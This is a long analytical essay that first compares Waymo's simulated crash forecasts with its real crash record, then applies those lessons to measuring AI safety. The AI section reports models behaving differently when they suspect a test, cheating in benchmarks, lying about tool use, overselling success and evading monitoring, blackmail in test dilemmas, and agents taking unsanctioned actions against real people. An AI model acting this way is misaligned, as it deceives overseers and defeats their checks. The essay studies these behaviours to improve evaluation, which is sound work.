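The most specific forecast comes from *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), which examined whether Waymo's software would have avoided the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the purpose of the work, reconstructed 91 of the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records.

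The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with the software. The initiator was the road user who made the first unexpected move, and the responder had to react to it. Excluding motorcycles, lorries, vehicles with trailers, roads with limits above 45 mph and places without a usable map left 72 crashes, with 52 initiators and 39 responders to replace.

The software might drive more slowly than the human had and miss the other vehicle by luck. To prevent this, the team timed each run so that the two would collide if neither reacted, and started the software far enough back for it to settle into normal driving. The other road user never braked or swerved. The team simulated each case five times and kept the worst result.

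As initiator, the software avoided all 52 crashes without any emergency manoeuvre. As responder, it avoided 32 of 39 (82%) and made four others less severe. In all four, a vehicle turned left across its path. In one of them, the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 29% to 12%. In the other three of the 39, another car hit the car it was driving from behind, as in the original crash.

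The perfect result for initiators is limited evidence of real-world safety. Most of these drivers had run a red light, pulled out into too small a gap or drifted out of their lane, which Waymo designs its software not to do. By the 3/p rule, 52 successes are also compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated car may cause crashes in ways that human drivers do not, and reruns of human crashes can't reveal those. The simulation also kept sensor performance at its average level and left out most of the surrounding traffic.

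### An attentive driver in the same conflicts

Police reported that many of the drivers in these crashes were impaired, so they were an easy standard for the software to beat. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the software with the reference model from Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing, which represents a sober, attentive driver. The model reacts after a delay that depends on how the situation develops, then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without swerving.

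The comparison covers 16 of the 39 responder cases. In 20 of the others, the software avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre, and in the remaining three the car was hit from behind. The software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%. The attentive driver avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

The remaining risk was 7% for the software and 16% for the attentive driver. This large difference comes from only six cases, all left turns, in which the software, the driver or both crashed. Waymo built both the software and the model of the attentive driver.

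The model copied the software's speed and caution up to the moment the conflict began, so the comparison covers only emergency reactions. A real attentive driver who had been going faster would probably have done worse than the model. In one case, though, the model's crash was slightly more dangerous than the real one because the model copied the software by driving at the speed limit, while the original driver had been going just below it. Even so, judging by the 84% figure, much of the software's advantage over the original drivers in these emergencies seems to have come from being sober and attentive.

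### How researchers build a human benchmark

A human benchmark is a crash rate for people driving on comparable roads:

human benchmark = vehicles involved in crashes / miles driven.

The formula counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's record gives the second kind of rate, because it includes only the fleet's own miles. According to Waymo, the United States had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make it look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

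The human benchmark also has to account for unreported crashes. Waymo uses an estimate that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so it raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles. Its own rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would be about 74% lower.

Some streets are more dangerous than others, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most. It can't do the same for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

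### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, dealt with unreported crashes differently. Companies must send NHTSA a description of each crash, and until 2025 this included very minor contacts. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read these descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police.

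The study covered 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. It excluded those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without an actual crash. Of the remaining 736, it classified 159 (22%) as definitely or possibly serious enough to report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

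| City | All crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | Difference | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 / 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 / 1.33 | −81% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 / 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 / 1.27 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 / 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 / 1.73 | −77% |
| Austin | 3.60 / 3.48 | +3% | 0 / 1.42 | −100% |

The Austin figures mean little, because Waymo had only two crashes there in about half a million miles. For San Francisco, Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The injury figures support this. About 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, as we would expect if San Francisco police record fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, the three larger cities look similar, although each figure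 is based on only two to seven Waymo crashes.

Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers could partly check their judgements against police involvement. The federal reports mention it in 68% of the crashes the researchers considered reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. The researchers counted all the doubtful crashes against Waymo, so the method probably overstates its crash rate somewhat. The injury figures are also uncertain, because in seven of Waymo's 64 crashes nobody knew whether anyone was hurt. Counting all seven as injury crashes would lower the overall reduction from 81% to 72%.

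### Serious injuries and deaths

Waymo has since extended its own comparison to more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
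| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The number of serious crashes was also three at the end of 2025, so Waymo has since added about 90 million miles in its four older cities without classifying another crash as serious. This is encouraging, but Waymo uses police reports to classify crashes and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Recent crashes are probably the most likely to be missing reports.

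Waymo does not list deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes through 2024, but at the human rate in their data, drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles. At the same rate, they would have had about six in Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so it contains between zero and three fatal crashes. Zero would be clearly fewer than six, but the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance.

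### Disputes over the comparison

Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The mix of roads could matter even within cities. In the Institute's data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so we can't tell whether Waymo drives more on slow streets or crashes more often on them. If it drives more on them, lower speeds may explain part of the reduction in injuries. Both comparisons also leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones.

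The estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the Institute's benchmark is 1.27 per million miles and Waymo's is 6.71, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. The main reason is probably geography, since the Institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo concentrated on the streets it serves. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below the Institute's. Comparing Waymo's rate with the Institute's benchmark is unfair, because Waymo counts every alleged injury and the Institute left out many minor complaints. Still, the reduction in a single city is much less certain than its statistical interval suggests.

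Empty cars also lower the injury count, since nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes. Waymo replies that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, and its airbags inflate even when the car is empty. This is a good argument that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction.

Waymo supplies the mileage figures, although the law requires it to report crashes. Insurance claims are a useful cross-check because people whose cars have been hit have a reason to file them. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re did this analysis with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

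Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, makes a different objection in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). He points out that crash studies miss unsafe behaviour that doesn't end in a collision, and mentions a traffic jam involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July.

The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the benchmark includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. It is suitable for judging whether Waymo makes the roads safer, but not whether Waymo drives as well as a careful person. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

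### Other fleets and the Cruise dragging

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough driverless mileage for this kind of comparison, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including those with test drivers, but could not calculate crash rates. Chen and Shladover (2024) did compare driverless Cruise and Waymo cars with supervised test cars and Uber drivers, but only in San Francisco.

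*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares companies by their mix of crash types. This requires no mileage data, so the paper can include every company that files federal reports. For example, right-angle collisions made up 29% of Cruise's reportable driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's. But a fleet with half as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so these shares can't show which company was safer.

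A crash count leaves out what a car does after the impact. In October 2023, a collision with another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably made the injuries worse. Cruise lost its driverless permits because of the crash.

A collision count would record one pedestrian crash, started by another driver, whether the car stopped at once or dragged the person along. Waymo's severity estimates would also have missed the difference, because Scanlon and colleagues calculated injury risk from the first impact alone in their reruns of fatal crashes. To include this kind of harm, a simulator has to keep running after the impact, represent a person lying against or under the car, and penalize any further injury the car causes.

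### Forecast and outcome by type of crash

The fatal-crash reruns suggested which types of crash the software would mostly avoid, though they did not forecast a crash rate. Because the researchers replaced one vehicle at a time, the share of crashes avoided can be roughly compared with the later reduction in crashes per vehicle mile. The next table compares the two, using Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026.

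| Type of crash | Avoided in the 2021 reruns | Injury crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's injury crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 (93%) | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 (40%) | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The crash records match the pattern in simulation well. The simulated software avoided most types of crash, but not those where another vehicle hit it from behind, and front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The same weakness appears in the Institute's data, where Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The uncertainty interval for the 40% figure includes no reduction.

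However, anyone could have predicted much of this without a simulator. A car that obeys traffic lights and never gets distracted will have fewer crashes at intersections, but other drivers can still hit it from behind. The simulated reruns also covered fatal crashes in one suburb, whereas the real-world outcomes are mostly minor injuries in five cities.

The agreement is worse for head-on crashes. The software avoided all three in the simulated reruns, but on the road Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, compared with the 13 expected at the human rate. Three simulated cases are too few to show that the simulator was wrong.

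The crash records and the simulation match most closely in place and severity for serious crashes in Phoenix. Waymo had one such crash where about 9.5 were expected, a reduction of 89%. In simulation, the software avoided the crash in 84 of the 91 reruns, or 92%. The two percentages are close, but with only one real crash, the real-world reduction could be anywhere from about 41% to more than 99%.

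The record also contains crashes that the reruns could not have predicted. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main cause of five of its 64 driverless crashes and possibly of five more. These crashes are consistent with the perfect result for initiators, because those reruns only tested whether the software would repeat the human drivers' mistakes.

### An attempted check of the crash rate

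Waymo's data from 2019 are the closest thing to a forecast of a crash rate. Schwall and colleagues counted 47 real and simulated contacts over 6.1 million miles, including eight severe enough to set off an airbag. That is about 1.3 airbag-level contacts per million miles, similar to Waymo's current human benchmark for Phoenix (1.32). Driverless cars later had an observed rate of about 0.29 per million.

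The forecast was therefore 4.5 times the outcome. Chance doesn't explain the difference, since the 95% interval for eight events runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 per million. But the ratio doesn't show that the simulator was too pessimistic, because several things changed at once:

forecast / outcome = simulator error × improvement in software × other changes.

Assuming the other changes had no effect, the simulator overstated the risk by 50% if the software became three times safer, and understated it by 50% if the software became nine times safer. A large improvement is plausible because Waymo's engineers used the 2019 takeovers to fix the software.

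Waymo also introduced a new vehicle and expanded from the Phoenix area to four other metropolitan areas, which now account for two thirds of its miles. Location may matter less than the other changes, because the observed rate in Phoenix alone is 0.30. The definition also changed. The researchers estimated from the impact whether an airbag would have inflated in the simulated contacts, whereas the later figure counts airbags that did inflate, including those in a third vehicle.

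### What a proper test would need

No developer appears to have published a dated crash rate from simulation and then the rate observed for the same software. Waymo says its crash record helps validate its process for approving new software, but its public safety data do not include a predicted rate to compare with the observed one.

In a proper test, the developer would publish the expected crash rate and its margin of error before release, or lodge them with an outside body, for a named software version, vehicle and operating domain. It would also have to specify in advance which outcome it would measure. Waymo (2025) shifted the focus of its public figures to the most severe outcomes in June 2025, which is reasonable for a safety report but would make a forecast harder to check. After release, the developer would publish miles and crashes for each version and city. Waymo currently combines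 all versions, partly because dividing the miles makes the results less precise.

Waymo now drives enough miles to test a simulator's crash forecast against its crash record. Suppose the simulator forecast 0.3 airbag crashes per million miles for one software version. If the forecast were right, that version would have about 15 such crashes over 50 million miles, and almost always between 8 and 23. If the true rate were twice the forecast, the count would fall outside that range almost nine times out of ten. Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in its four older cities in the first half of 2026, so the test would take a little over three months if the whole fleet used the same version.

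The same test would not work for serious injuries. At Waymo's current rate of about 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, 50 million miles would produce about 0.5 such crashes on average. Even if the true rate were three times the forecast, the fleet would often have one or none.

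## What this teaches about safety metrics for general AI systems

Like developers of driverless cars, developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on test scores because the worst harms are too rare to count before release. The same is true for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks such as writing and running code. Most of the weaknesses of driving scores also apply to these tests, and there is a new one, which is that language models can often recognise a test. Reports of AI incidents also provide no rate equivalent to crashes per mile. But OpenAI has forecast how often a model would misbehave and checked the forecast after release, which no driving developer appears to have done for crashes.

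### What the scores count

Driving scores leave out a lot, but people agree much more on what a collision is than on what makes a chatbot "harmless". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

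The choice of questions can also bias a benchmark score. Questions reused from a maths exam that bans calculators will have numbers that are easy to work with, so the score won't predict performance on questions with harder numbers. NAVSIM has a similar bias because it leaves out scenes in which the human driver came too close to another vehicle.

The review's percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers conference papers up to 2024. Only 8% of the benchmarks dealt with alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. Companies' pre-release tests may be better or worse.

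Comparing several tests can show whether they measure what they should. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, tests of the same trait should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other traits (discriminant validity). If two honesty scores correlate as strongly with a maths score as with each other, both may mostly measure general ability. Traffic volume confounds near-miss studies in the same way.

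Averages can also hide unreliable behaviour. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time will complete it five times in a row only 59% of the time. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly.

### Models that recognise a test

A driving policy may respond to flaws in simulated images, as comma.ai's did, but its training doesn't teach it what a test is. Language models learn about tests from the text they train on, and most tests look very different from ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as a test or real use, and automated monitors searched the tested model's written reasoning.

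| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers how the model is overseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for gaming the grading | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

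The classification figures show that tests contain obvious clues, but they don't show whether the tested model noticed them. A model may, however, recognise more than its written reasoning reveals. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

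Recognising a test matters if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told two Claude models that a task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a quick experiment on one task. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

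*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite gap, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect explanations moved the results in opposite directions. The sentence in peralice's experiment also hinted at the test's purpose, so the two findings may be consistent. Tests of language models can therefore overstate or understate risk, as driving simulators can, but the error may depend on what the model infers about the test.

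A low score is hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. If an older model breaks the rules in 40% of test scenarios and a newer one in 3%, but the newer model suspects a test in 95% of the scenarios, its lower score may not mean it would break the rules less often in real use.

The newer model may be safer, or it may behave better when it suspects a test, or both. Suppose it still breaks the rules in 40% of the cases where it doesn't suspect a test, which are 5% of the total. Those cases add 2 percentage points to the overall rate, and a rate of about 1% in the suspected tests brings it to 3%. The score is therefore compatible with no improvement in situations the model takes to be real, and also with a large improvement everywhere. Running the same scenarios with and without the clues would help settle the question. So would measuring the rate in real use, but that depends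 on monitoring, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors rely on are weakening.

More realistic tests of general AI systems give fewer clues that they are tests, but unlike driving simulations, they can cause real harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that agents in a cybersecurity test were given internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a few runs they acted against real people and systems. Forkast reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI paused its riskiest tests while it tightened internet access and set up live monitoring.

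### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid most of these clues by replaying real conversations, much as log replay reuses real drives. They take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, remove identifying details, cut each conversation after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the sample is random, common and rare requests appear in roughly their real proportions, which provides the exposure data that most driving scores lack.

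This is an open-loop test by the definitions used for driving, because the user can't respond to the new reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. Agents are harder to test this way, because each command can change what the next one returns. For coding agents, the team had another language model imitate the tools and gave it access to a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. When a model was given pairs of one real and one simulated run and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

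The table compares some of the forecasts for ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 with the rates that OpenAI measured after the release.

| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | Previous model, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
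| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers also applied the method retrospectively to two earlier releases. Across all three releases, rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the method was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the standard set in 16.

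The forecasts did less well when compared with assuming that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the measured rate than this assumption for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no better on average by the measure the team had registered in advance. It did better on the rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Forecast and measured rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this overstates the method's success because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common from one model to the next.

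The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. If the set-up had matched the service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team revised its forecasts after the release but before looking at the results.

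The same automated grader counted misbehaviour before and after the release, so both counts omit any kind of misbehaviour it misses. Accelerated crash estimates have a similar weakness when researchers check them against slower runs of the same simulator. The grader's misbehaviour rates also don't measure harm, so they are more like records of hard braking than of injuries.

### Correcting automated graders with human labels

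People can check the grader's work, but only on a small sample. Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many automated ones, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Let Y_i be the human label for conversation i, with 1 for misbehaviour and 0 otherwise, and let f_i be the grader's label. If n conversations have both labels and N others have only the grader's, the estimated rate is

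(1/n) Σ (Y_i − λf_i) + (1/N) Σ λf_j.

This is the control-variate estimator used for matched drives, with human labels in place of real drives. The basic version sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, adjusts λ to make the estimate more precise, so a poor grader has little influence.

Suppose the grader flags 4.0% of 100,000 conversations. In a separate random sample of 1,000, it flags 42 and human reviewers flag 30. With λ = 1, the estimate is 3.0% − 4.2% + 4.0% = 2.8%. This is slightly below the human reviewers' 3.0% because, by chance, the grader flagged a larger share of the sample than of the 100,000 conversations.

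The number of human labels this saves depends on the squared correlation between the grader and the humans. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human judges in 68.34% of comparisons between two chatbots' answers. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, the correlation would be about 0.37, which would save only about 13% of the labels.

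If the reviewers find no cases, the tuned λ is zero and the grader's labels don't help, as with rare crashes. Human labels are less reliable than the outcomes of real drives, though. A real drive shows whether the car crashed, but a reviewer may not notice that a fluent answer is false, and the method treats the reviewer's label as correct.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Even a perfect grader can't count failures that never occur in the sample. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks with extreme value theory, which traffic researchers also use to predict crashes from near misses.

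Language models are easier to test in this respect, because a tester can repeat exactly the same query many times. A query that has produced only safe answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability. They measure it by repeating the query. For a specific answer, they instead calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

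Let p_n be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, the researchers expect

−ln p_n ≈ C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. They fit this curve to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the queries become ten times as rare. On the curve, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold step, to 2.67 and then 1.78. One query in 100,000 would then have at least a 1-in-60 chance of producing a harmful answer, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably have found none nearly so risky.

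The researchers tested the extreme value method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Some errors were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

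This evidence is better than the evidence for extreme value estimates in driving, because the researchers could check their forecasts against large samples of the event itself. But those samples were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while large services handle billions of queries a day. The test queries also came from the same source as the queries being forecast. Real users change what they ask, and attackers, unlike bad weather, adapt to a system's defences. The curve could also miss a failure with a separate cause, such as one triggered only by a rare topic, just as near misses may not show that a car sometimes fails to recognise pedestrians.

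### Training to the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when developers train a model on situations like those used to test it. The test used fictional dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets, whose size they measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

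| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid the misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

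Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Training on the advice conversations improved the audit results, although they looked much less like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had also trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

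These experiments isolate the effect of the training data better than comparisons between driving policies do, because the researchers started from the same model each time. However, the audits are also tests, so they don't show how much either kind of training reduced misbehaviour in real use. If a developer then releases whichever version scores best, choosing by a noisy score makes the result look even better.

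Models also exploit faulty tests, as navigation robots did when they slid along simulated walls. The Decoder reports that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cheating. Counting runs with cheating as successes would make the models look more capable than they are.

### Incidents without a denominator

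Waymo's crash record can be compared with human driving because it includes the miles driven and reasonably clear definitions of a crash. Reports of AI incidents usually don't include how much the systems were used. If reported incidents double while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third, but the reports alone would make the models appear to be getting worse. Incident counts are also less reliable than crash counts, because a crash leaves damage and often another person with a reason to report it, whereas a user may never find out that an answer was false.

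Anyone with complete logs can calculate how often a behaviour occurs. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained severe cases of overselling success, and about 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so these rates do not represent all coding agents.

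Studies also use different units. Zhang counts sessions, OpenAI counts replies and AISI's incident figures count test runs. A single session may include hundreds of actions, so a 2% rate per session could be a tiny rate per action. Miles are also imperfect, since some roads are more dangerous than others, but every company measures them the same way. The studies also lack an obvious human benchmark. Police and insurers record human crashes, but nobody seems to keep a comparable record of how often human programmers overstate their results.

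### Practical rules

The evidence from both fields supports several rules for developers and for anyone who relies on their scores:

1. **State the claim and the harm.** OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports say what claim they test and give evidence that the result is valid. The score must also count the right harm. In the van experiment, simulated collisions alone would have favoured the policy that did worse on the road.
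2. **Vary the clues that suggest a test.** One added sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths, so a single version of a scenario can give a very misleading rate.
3. **Secure the test before making it more realistic.** AISI's agents reached real people because the test gave them real internet access.
4. **Compare forecasts with "no change".** OpenAI's method did better than its standard difficult prompts, but for GPT-5.4 it did not clearly beat the previous model's rates.
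5. **Have people label a random sample.** It should include conversations that the grader passed, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what the grader misses.
6. **Say what a clean result could have missed.** By the 3/p rule, 1,000 runs without a failure rule out only rates above about 0.3%. Williams and colleagues set their detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies, which would still allow nearly 30,000 cases per billion.
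7. **Keep some audits out of training and model selection.** Kutasov and colleagues found the limits of training on similar dilemmas only because they had separate audits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise lists adversarial audits separately from fixed tests and deployment simulation.
8. **Publish incidents with the amount of use, for each model version.** A total for all of a company's models, like Waymo's combined mileage, can't test a forecast for one version.
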